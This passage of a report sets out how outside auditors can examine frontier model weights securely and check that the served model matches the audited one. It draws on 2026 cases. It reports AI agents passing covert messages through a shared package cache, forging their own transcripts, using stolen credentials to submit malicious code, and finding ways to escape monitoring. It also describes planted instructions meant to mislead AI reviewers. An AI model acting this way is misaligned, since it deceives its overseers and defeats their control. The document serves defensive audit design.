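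Vetting makes it harder for a thief to join the team, but it cannot show whether an honest auditor will later give in to a bribe or threat, or fall for a trick. A developer could also misuse vetting to exclude critics. Patent courts limit this danger by setting a deadline for the code's owner to object and requiring the owner to justify any objection. An audit contract could do the same.

### Bringing in the auditor's code and data

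Auditors arrive with test questions, reference answers, scoring programs and tools for analysing activations. Someone has to inspect the programs before those programs can access the weights. A malicious scoring program could, for instance, hide pieces of the weights in the last digits of its scores. After the inspection, staff record a hash of every file so that anyone can later check that the auditors ran the approved version.

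*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed requirements for RAND's highest security level, would allow only authorised software to run on systems that need direct access to the weights. All of these systems would be in a "Weight Enclave", an air-gapped part of the network within a single building. Studying a model's internals and fine-tuning it both count as direct access, so most white-box audit tools would need approval.

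The shared stores from which programmers install ready-made software packages can also undermine isolation. OpenAI's agents had access to such a store, called Artifactory, while they worked on hacking exercises in separate environments. METR found that agents noticed traces of one another in the store's cache and began leaving messages there by creating folders, which required only the permissions for installing packages. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. An audit machine therefore needs its own read-only copy of the packages, cut off from the company's shared store.

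A developer's engineer who inspects the auditors' test files learns the tests, so it would help to separate the programs from the questions. The developer can inspect a general program that loads questions and records answers, while someone outside the company checks that the question files contain only text and that the machine won't run them as programs. For tests of AI agents, that outside checker also has to consider any instructions to the agent in the text.

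### Preparing the machine

Staff load the agreed checkpoint, install the approved tools, close unused ports and create temporary accounts. They also have to show that the checkpoint is the right one. A trial run with a harmless open model can reveal faults before anyone exposes the real weights.

The machine needs a lot of memory. Servers commonly hold eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. Kimi K2's weights would fill 1,050 gigabytes, or 93 per cent. The remaining 78 gigabytes, just under 10 per chip, must hold everything the model computes while it runs, including its working record of a conversation. Auditors who run many long conversations at once would soon need a second server.

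A laptop in a locked room is too slow for this job. It could store the files, but even with 128 gigabytes of memory it could hold only about an eighth of the weights at once, so it would have to keep fetching weights from its drive. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion weights to produce each word fragment, and a fast drive, at 7 gigabytes a second, would take about 4.6 seconds to supply them. An answer of 1,000 fragments would take 76 minutes, and 10,000 such answers would take nearly a year and a half. The locked-down laptop that Volkov and colleagues describe avoids this problem because the developer's servers do the computing and the laptop only displays the results.

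Fine-tuning needs even more memory. A common method uses two bytes for each weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the training. At 16 bytes per weight, 1.05 trillion weights need 16.8 terabytes. This would fill 120 H200s, or fifteen servers, not counting working memory.

Low-rank adaptation needs much less memory than retraining all the weights. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, replacing a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, and *B* is 16 columns wide, the add-on has 256,000 numbers instead of 64 million, or 0.4 per cent. At that ratio, an add-on for the whole of Kimi K2 would have 4.2 billion numbers and need about 67 gigabytes of memory to train. That would take up most of the spare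 memory on a single server, so two servers would be a more realistic minimum.

The choice of machine also affects who can interfere with the review. Auditors already work within developers' systems. For example, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks working from inside Anthropic. A site run by someone independent of both the developer and the auditor would be a larger change.

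| | Company workstation linked to the developer's cluster | Air-gapped server on the premises | Machine at a neutral site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay on the servers that already hold them | New copy in the room | New copy outside the developer's direct control |
| Computing power | Developer can add more during the review | Fixed when the room is set up | Fixed, and the custodian has to obtain it |
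| Main protection | Limits on what can pass from the cluster to the workstation | No network route to the outside | Neither side can change the machine or its records alone |
| Main weakness | An intruder or AI agent may exploit the connection | People and drives can carry data across the gap | Risk during transport, and another site to guard |
| Who could see the auditor's tests | Developer's engineers, through server logs | Developer's supervisors and technicians | The custodian |
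| Status | Practice for reviews of internal systems and records; proposal for weights | Practice for source code and classified work; proposal for audits of frontier weights | Practice for government use of some models; proposal for independent weight audits |

The linked workstation is probably the best choice for most tests, because it avoids making a new copy of the weights and gives auditors enough computing power. The air-gapped server makes more sense for a copy trained not to refuse dangerous requests, or for an agent that might try to escape. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would allow a middle option, with the weights inside the enclave and a guarded boundary that lets in code and queries.

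A neutral site is useful mainly when neither side trusts the other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on AI risk, sets out a design for such cases. One set of devices would record evidence from the network, and people would evaluate it later in an air-gapped environment. There, powerful servers would repeat the AI computations, while small, simple machines would compare the results and control what information may leave. Specialists can inspect a simple machine far more thoroughly than a rack of AI servers. The design is meant for checking how someone has used their chips, so an audit of a model's behaviour would need further tools.

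### The supervised session

Auditors leave their devices outside, sign in and unlock their accounts with a physical security key. A supervisor watches for cameras, storage drives and attempts to open the equipment. The machine records the auditors' commands, and a security team reviews the record. Hurel and colleagues recommend security keys and session logs for external evaluations, whether or not they take place on site.

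A supervisor can catch someone plugging in a drive but may not understand the programs on the screen. One command can also start thousands of test runs, too many for anyone to follow. Automatic limits on outgoing data and computing time have to cover what the supervisor misses.

The tested model may also interfere with the log. METR reports that OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small but successful forgeries, in which the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. Auditors should therefore record an agent's actions on a separate device that the agent cannot reach, and compare that record with the transcript.

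### Why the analysis has to happen in the room

Auditors cannot simply collect activations and study them off site. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, each of which passes on 7,168 numbers for every word fragment. At two bytes per number, that is about 875 kilobytes per fragment. A million fragments, roughly the text of several novels, would produce about 875 gigabytes, nearly as much data as the weights. Detailed activations can also help someone reconstruct the weights, so output reviewers should rarely release them in bulk.

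AI assistants have to run inside the room for the same reason. Auditors increasingly need them because no team can read everything a test produces. In the OpenAI investigation, METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Pasting a transcript into an online assistant sends it to another company's servers, and an air-gapped machine can't reach an online assistant. The room therefore needs the assistant's weights and chips to run them. An open model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single H200 with enough memory left to run it. An assistant as large as Kimi K2 would need eight more chips.

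*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) explores a related arrangement, in which an AI auditor examines private material within a protected part of a computer and reports its conclusions. For now, the design depends on outside AI services for the auditor's model, though the paper predicts that developers will soon offer versions that run under the same protection.

The developer may offer its own model as the only assistant. This is convenient, and the model may be better than any open one, but it weakens the audit. The developer could record the auditors' questions. The assistant might share the tested model's blind spots because the same company trained both in similar ways. If the assistant is the tested model itself, a model with a hidden objective would be helping the auditors check for one. METR has already depended on OpenAI in a similar way. OpenAI gave it free use of its models for experiments,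 worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate, and unusually high usage limits to speed up the analysis.

Auditors can check such an assistant by mixing transcripts that contain a known problem into the real ones. If it finds 40 of 50 planted transcripts, it probably misses between 11 and 33 per cent of similar problems, allowing for chance. This result is weak evidence about subtler faults, so people still need to read a random sample of the transcripts that the assistant cleared. Bringing an open model from a different developer as a second reader would also help, even if it is weaker.

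The audited company could also plant text that instructs an AI assistant to ignore a problem. *Agentic Witnessing* limits this by hashing all the files before the audit begins. The company would have to plant its instructions before it knew the auditor's questions, and could not add better ones later.

### Keeping the auditor's tests from the developer

Many good safety tests are unpublished so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. In a supervised room, the developer's staff may see the tests on a screen, in the files they inspect or in the server's logs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations of closed models have to protect both sides' secrets, which here means the auditor's tests as well as the developer's weights.

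Simple organisational measures can help keep the auditors' tests confidential. Security staff can watch the auditors' hands and devices without seeing their screens, and the developer can bar the people who train the model from the room and its logs. Auditors can also hold some tests in reserve and, once they use a test, assume the developer knows it. These measures are cheap, but the first two depend on the developer keeping its word.

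A sealed log gives the developer fewer opportunities to read or alter the record. The machine encrypts each entry with a key that neither side holds alone, so the developer and auditor can open the log only together, for example in a dispute. It also links the entries by hashes so that later changes can be detected. If *e*ₙ is the latest entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ the previous hash, the machine computes *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), so each hash depends on every entry up to that point. A common hash method produces 64 characters, which is short enough for the auditor to copy the last hash onto paper at the end of each day. If someone then changes an earlier entry, the recomputed chain will no longer end in those characters. Neither the encryption nor the hashes can reveal an event that the machine never recorded.

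*Agentic Witnessing* uses linked transcripts of this kind. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also tests sealed records, to check whether a contractor fine-tuned a model as promised. Its tests used four open models of up to 14 billion parameters. The auditor picks parts of the training and repeats them. The auditor sees the checkpoints and training data for those parts, so the method protects the record's integrity better than its secrecy.

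Another remedy is a neutral custodian that receives the tests from the auditor and the model from the developer, runs the tests on the model, and releases only the agreed results. Holding both sides' secrets makes the custodian a tempting target. The US nuclear weapons agency's tests of Claude came close to this arrangement because the agency kept its classified questions to itself, but the agency was also the auditor.

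Hardware called a secure enclave could serve as the custodian. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted while in use, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. It also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which the developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test. The enclave runs the test, publishes the result with hashes of the weights and code, and afterwards keeps nothing that could leak the questions.

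Tinfoil (2026), which sells such a platform, describes working with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on grey-box evaluations of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that a team has used enclaves with PySyft, a tool for analysing data without seeing it, to evaluate a small language model while keeping both sides' material confidential. It describes the technique as too inefficient for frontier models without significant improvements.

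Enclaves suit a fixed test that both sides can approve in advance, but are much less suited to an open-ended search, because an auditor has to load another approved program to follow up an odd result. For a search, separate security staff and a sealed log are more practical today, with the most valuable tests reserved for an enclave or a custodian.

### Output review

At the end of a session, auditors make a folder of the notes, charts and files they want to take away. A reviewer checks it for weights, training methods and dangerous instructions, then copies the approved files to a new device. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results as a high risk for accidental exposure. A transcript that proves a model can help with a biological weapon may also help someone build one, so the auditors may take away a score and leave the transcript in the room.

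*SL5 Standard for AI Security* would cap the data leaving the enclave and require larger transfers to be carried on encrypted drives under guard. At 10 megabytes a day, removing Kimi K2's weights would take about 287 years. But the same limit would allow out more than 3,000 pages of text a day, which is more than anyone can check carefully in an evening, so text needs a much lower limit.

Rounding scores reduces how much hidden data an output file can carry. A file of 100,000 scores at full precision takes up 800 kilobytes, and malicious code could use most of that for hidden data. If the reviewer rounds each score between 0 and 1 to three decimal places, the file can carry only about 125 kilobytes. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a more formal way to limit output. Auditors would work through a standard interface that hides the raw weights, and every result would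 pass through a controlled exit that limits how much anyone can extract. The paper's architecture is a proposal rather than an account of an audit at a developer.

A reviewer who works for the developer can also block results because they are embarrassing. In the OpenAI investigation, the company could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version METR gave OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. But METR could state at the top of the report whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. A weight review should have a similar safeguard for files leaving the room, with a written reason for each refused file and a sealed copy of the original.

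### Wiping copies, ending access and keeping evidence

When the tests end, staff erase the altered copies of the model, the stored activations and any backups. If they encrypted the storage from the start, they can destroy the key, which makes any data they missed there unreadable. They also need a list of every copy the auditors made, because automatic backups on a shared cluster can be easy to miss. Copies are easier to track on an isolated server.

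The fine-tuning method affects the danger at this stage. A fully retrained copy works on its own. A low-rank add-on for Kimi K2 would be only about 8.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number and easier to smuggle out, but it is of little use without the original weights.

Accounts should expire automatically on the agreed date. Hurel and colleagues also recommend a checklist for the end of the engagement and a search for dormant accounts. The checklist has to include door passes, security keys and any access the developer added during the review.

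Wiping everything would destroy the evidence for the auditors' findings. If the developer later denies that the model showed a dangerous ability, the auditors need more than their own report. The evidence package that accompanies *ReplayAudit* includes settings, logs and results, along with 1,689 source files. It omits 172 large files from the models and their training, listing only their locations and hashes. The package is enough to check the recorded decisions and recalculate the reported figures, but repeating the audits in full also requires the missing files, the same versions of the model and data, and suitable hardware.

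A weight review could make the same division. The auditors or a neutral custodian would keep a sealed package of test code, questions, settings, scores and logs, and the developer would keep the original checkpoint for an agreed period. If either side disputed a result, both could return to the room, verify the checkpoint's hash and repeat the test. A repeated fine-tuning run may differ slightly because of rounding on the chips, so the two sides should agree in advance how close the results have to be.

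## How to check that the model in the room is the one in use

An audit of one set of weights is of little use if the public uses another. A developer could put a well-behaved checkpoint in the room and run a different one on its live service, or its engineers could load the wrong version by mistake. Employees may also use an internal version with fewer safeguards. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes the same problem for private models with published test scores, where customers want to know that the model answering them is the one that got the good score.

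Auditors can compare the model files, or they can compare the answers that the two models give.

### Comparing the files

Cryptographic hashes can show whether two copies of a weight file are identical, since changing a single weight changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, or to recover the weights from the hash. A developer can therefore commit to a model by publishing its hash, as *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) suggests, without revealing the weights.

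A check could go as follows:

1. Before seeing the auditors' tests, the developer hashes the checkpoint and gives the auditors the result. A developer that saw the tests first could train a version to pass them and commit to that one.
2. In the room, the auditors run their own hashing program on the files that the test machine will load.
3. The auditors, or an engineer they watch, run the same program on the files that the live servers load.
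4. If the three hashes match, the files are the same. If one differs, the developer has to explain why.

Hashing the 1.05 terabytes of Kimi K2 at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a faster method that splits the data into chunks, hashes them in parallel, and hashes the list of results. Changing any chunk, or the order of the chunks, still changes the final hash.

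*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) requires a commitment to be both binding and hiding, using the example of an insurance company that might switch models after passing an audit. Binding means the company cannot later present a different model under the same commitment, and hiding means the commitment reveals nothing about the model. A plain hash is not perfectly hiding, because anyone who already has the same file can hash it and see the match. Hashing the file together with a secret random number prevents this.

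### Where the hash check breaks down

The developer owns the machine that computes the hash, so a dishonest developer could make it print the expected hash without reading any weights. Auditors can prevent this by choosing a random number on the spot and asking for the hash of that number followed by the file, which nobody could have prepared in advance. But the developer could still keep the right file on the drive and load a different one into the chips. Secure hardware that signs a statement of what it is running would help. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a promising way to prove a model's identity, but it works only if the company running the service adopts it.

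*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes tying individual answers to the committed model. While the model writes, the server records the scores the model gives to possible next words, and sends the user a commitment to those scores along with the answer. Random audits can then check the records, which take up about one kilobyte per word fragment, or a gigabyte per million. In a weight review, auditors could recompute a sample of the scores in the room, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.

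Honest developers can fail the hash check too. Many services run a compressed copy of the model, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory and therefore has a different hash. The auditors can run the developer's compression program in the room on the file they examined, then hash the result. This works only if the program produces exactly the same file every time. The auditors should also repeat some safety tests on the compressed copy, since compression can change a model's behaviour.

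A hash of the weights doesn't cover anything outside the weight files. A system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) or a filter can change the answers without changing the hash. The developer can commit to those files as well, but it may edit them often.

Later training changes the weights, so the hash from the audit no longer matches. An ordinary hash cannot show whether the new version is a close relative of the old one or a different model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes recording a different kind of fingerprint during training, designed to let verifiers later link a checkpoint to that record. Auditors would still have to decide how much retraining calls for a new audit.

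### Comparing the answers

In a behavioural check, auditors send the same prompts to the model in the room and to the live service, so they do not have to trust what the developer says about its servers.

Suppose that each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and that a substitute differs from the audited model on a fraction *p* of prompts. The chance that *n* independent prompts all fail to reveal the difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the substitute differs on 1 per cent of prompts, 300 prompts will reveal it with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If it differs on 0.1 per cent, the auditors need about 3,000 prompts to reach the same probability. A model with a secret trigger might differ on almost no ordinary prompts, and then no practical number would be enough.

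The calculation also depends on the service treating the auditors like other customers. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The auditors' prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic and come from ordinary accounts.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Services usually choose each word partly at random, and even with this switched off, rounding on different chips can change an answer. Suppose a service's answers differ from those of the model in the room on 2 per cent of prompts if it runs the same model, and on 3 per cent if it runs a substitute. In 300 prompts, the auditors would expect six differences from the same model and nine from the substitute, but chance often moves such counts by two or three. To keep the risks of a false alarm and a missed substitute to 5 per cent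 each, they would need about 2,600 prompts.

### Tests that allow for randomness

Researchers have developed better tests mainly to catch companies that charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from the known model to test whether both come from the same distribution. The project also released a million model outputs.

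Cai and colleagues tested several ways of checking which model a provider is using when the provider wants to avoid detection. Asking a model its name did not reveal its size or whether it was compressed, and a system prompt could make it claim to be a different model. Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing at telling compressed copies from originals. The two-sample test usually missed compressed versions of smaller models. Comparing the probabilities that the service assigns to each word worked better, but some services do not disclose them, and Anthropic's did not in March 2025.

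*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the live model and ranks it among many answers from a model the auditor can run. If the models are the same, the live answer should be equally likely to take any rank. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic so that a provider cannot pick them out.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses another source of false alarms. Honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The auditor uses the known weights to measure how surprising each word of a live answer is. The whole answer's score is *z* = *S* / √*V*, where *S* is the total surprise minus the amount expected if the known model had written the answer, and *V* is the expected variance of that total.

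The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores for all the answers average about zero. This removes shifts that affect every answer, such as those from a different temperature setting. Answers that still have *z* above 3 are suspicious. The auditor raises an alarm if there are more of these than the known model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 services that appeared honest. The table gives the detection rates in simulated audits where a substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers instead of the model Qwen3.8-27B.

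| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, provider's usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests did not help with the 0 per cent case, and the test caught the substitution in only 7 per cent of such audits when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. This is a serious gap for a safety audit because the most likely substitute is an earlier or later version of the same model. The substitute is easier to catch if it writes every answer, but *API-TAIL* does not remove the need to compare files.

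In the same experiments, adapted versions of the two-sample and ranking tests never detected the main substitutes. That comparison comes from the company behind the competing method, and both tests had to tolerate a wide range of settings. *API-TAIL* also treats a default system prompt as legitimate variation, but a safety auditor may need to know about it. The auditor should therefore test the effects of prompts and filters separately.

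These methods work well in a supervised room because auditors can collect answers from the live service beforehand, carry them in as text, and score them against the weights. Only the result has to leave the room. To check the version that employees use, auditors also need an account on the company's internal service.

After the visit, auditors no longer have the weights to compare with, but they can still monitor the service for changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for detecting changes such as fine-tuning, compression and new system prompts, using ordinary queries and few tokens. The contract could require the developer to explain any detected change or invite the auditors back.

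### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain faced a similar problem with its telephone networks. Operators used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and officials worried it might create security risks. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff examined the company's products and source code for weaknesses.

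Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In June 2013, a parliamentary committee warned of "Huawei effectively policing themselves", as ISPreview (2013) reported. The committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the reviewers instead.

The UK National Security Adviser's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), rejected that idea. It concluded that Huawei's own employees could get complete access to its code, equipment and engineers, while outsiders would be hindered by the company's nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. But it recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that a new board oversee the centre.

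The board began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government and the telephone operators. GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement.

Reviewers needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services hold. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* records that three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. They could do their core work only in the secure building, so the pandemic reduced their output.

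The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence every year, using staff with the same clearance. Its audit for 2020 found that the safeguards worked, but that Huawei had been late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested. The board was satisfied that the delays had not harmed the reviews. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

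The centre's hardest problem was showing that it had reviewed the right code. A build process turns source code into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The centre wanted to build each product from the source code it held and check that the result was equivalent to the binary used in British networks.

The centre first tried in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the following year. By then, the centre and Huawei were working on four trial products, and after considerable effort they could build one of them repeatably. No British operator could use that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks could not provide.

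In 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that it still could not be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code used in British networks. Some of Huawei's tools did not produce the same output each time, and its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. The board attributed the security defects the centre found to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

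The centre had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019. This gave the HCSEC Oversight Board confidence that the centre had inspected the specific products in British networks, though it still found major defects in their quality. The board called the matching "a bespoke project" and doubted that it would last. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four operators, so the centre had to examine each one separately. For 2020, the board again reported eight matched builds, as it had expected, and Huawei had promised to extend matching to all the network products it sold in Britain.

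Matching model weights should be easier, because the live service can load the same file that the auditors examined. Compressed copies are different files, so they raise part of the problem Huawei had, especially if a developer runs several on different chips. An audit contract could require a complete list of the versions in use and a repeatable way to produce each one from the audited checkpoint. The Huawei centre had neither when it opened, and it took about nine years to match its first eight builds.

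Even a perfect match would show only that the auditors had examined the right model. The HCSEC Oversight Board likewise said that linking source code to the binary gives no assurance that the product is secure. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, before it had matched most of the products.

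## How outside reviewers worked inside AI companies in 2026

The Huawei centre was permanent, had its own building and held the source code it examined. The outside reviewers who entered AI companies in 2026 stayed for days, weeks or months, and mostly studied records, monitoring systems and model behaviour. As far as the published terms show, none of them received a copy of a frontier model's weights.

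### Sampling, internals and weights

In most of the 2026 arrangements, "access to checkpoints" meant sampling. The developer's servers ran the checkpoint, which is a file of model weights, and the auditor sent prompts and collected the answers. The phrase could also mean broader access, up to taking a copy of the weights away on a drive. The checkpoint being sampled could be a version that no customer had used, but the auditor still saw only outputs, so Charnock and colleagues place this kind of work at AL1, their black-box level.

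Auditors can still learn a lot by sampling a series of checkpoints. If a model hides its mistakes in 2 per cent of answers at one checkpoint and in 20 per cent at the next, the auditors know which stretch of training to examine.

An auditor who analyses a model's internals also receives activations or gradients, but the weights can stay on the developer's servers. An auditor holds the weights if they have the files or an account that can read and copy them. They can then sample the model and study its internals without asking anyone, but they could also lose the weights.

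### Questionnaires and remote tests

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies in February and March 2026. OpenAI answered a questionnaire for the report and updated its answers on key claims in June, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint for that test and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR used the model through an API and could read its unedited reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool.

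METR could do this work remotely, without a company laptop. It had more access than a customer, but it was still sampling the model's outputs. A questionnaire can cover matters that prompting can't reveal, such as how a company monitors its own agents, but a remote evaluator has to take many of the answers on trust. Checking them requires someone inside the company, and METR had begun to try this too, with the researcher who worked within Anthropic for weeks.

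### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days on its premises over three visits, and published their report on 26 August. METR took no payment for the work.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Six of the investigation's seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the design of the hacking exercise had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI and METR left out how that behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

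About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers therefore could not sample from it, study its internals or access its weights. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5 per cent or so of the agents.

The reviewers also could not search OpenAI's systems for records. They asked for data and OpenAI's staff supplied it, several times adding to what they had already sent. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and how the company had assembled the data. METR describes these researchers as forthcoming.

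Reviewers who depend on supplied data need a way to find out what is missing, and here they used the agents' message board. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each. They linked 15 of these messages to the attack on Hugging Face, but could trace only three of the 15 to agents in the first set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and could trace a quarter of them to that set.

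OpenAI had chosen those first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, but the search missed most of what mattered. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 transcripts in which an agent had accessed the message board during the incident. METR estimated that the agents in the combined set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were still missing.

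If the reviewers had left after the two days originally planned, they would have based their account of the attack on a minority of its participants' records, perhaps without knowing it. Nothing in this episode suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything. But a weight review has the same weakness whenever auditors rely on the developer to choose which checkpoints, logs or test results they see.

The reviewers had to take OpenAI's word for some facts. For example, the company attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that the reviewers were missing no critical steps from the days before 7 July. METR noticed no sign of redaction.

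The reviewers wrote parts of the report away from OpenAI's premises, where they could no longer look things up. As a result, according to METR's notes to the report, they lost track of which agent had produced one passage of reasoning and could not fully confirm several other details. Auditors who are not allowed to take records away should plan to write most of the report on site, or to return for a day to check the draft.

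### Reading the records with AI agents

The inquiry had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was far more text than three people could read in six days. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words and takes 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them, which is not enough to read two transcripts of that length.

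The reviewers delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which directed other agents, so OpenAI's rate limit on the model determined how much they could examine. The limit was 40 million tokens a minute at first, and the reviewers often searched only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. OpenAI raised it to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, reading them all once would take 65 minutes at the first limit and 6.5 minutes at the last.

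The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

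GPT-5.6 Sol was also reviewing its own conduct, since it produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set. The reviewers did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but METR says it cannot rule that out.

They tried to limit these problems by rewording their instructions, checking samples by hand and reading some passages chosen at random. This was hard because a short extract made little sense without the long exchange around it. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

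Mother Jones fairly concludes that this was not exactly a complete study, but METR replies that no team could have done the work in the time available without AI, and the arithmetic supports this. The reviewers could test how many agents used the message board by tracing individual messages to their authors. Findings about what the agents intended deserve less confidence because they depend much more on passages that GPT-5.6 Sol picked out and summarised.

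### The monitoring pilot

While that inquiry was under way, METR and Redwood were testing a different arrangement at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organization examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA reports that both researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They had access to internal code and documentation and to some technical staff.

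This arrangement comes closest to the supervised room described earlier, with an escort, company equipment and a fixed end date. The researchers found several ways agents could have escaped monitoring or exceeded their permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

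The published list of what the two researchers could use does not include weights, and testing monitoring software does not require them. But someone who can read internal code and explore internal infrastructure may find a route to the weights that the terms do not cover. This is a good reason to escort reviewers even when nobody plans to open a weight file.

OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the three-week pilot, so the researchers assessed it as it stood on and before their first day. Auditors can avoid this problem with a model by fixing one checkpoint at the start, but they usually cannot freeze the systems around it because the company has to keep running them.

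### The September pledges and Anthropic's evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and used the phrase "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find faults, assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intends) and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators are to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. According to the announcement, many details are still being worked out,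 and no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

The description omits the number of evaluators and the length of their stay. It also does not specify which kind of employee "comparable to an employee's" refers to, and an engineer who maintains the training cluster has very different access from a lawyer who reviews contracts.

The choice of Accenture also raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already ran a joint business group with the company it would assess, under a partnership announced in December 2025. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would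 not meet.

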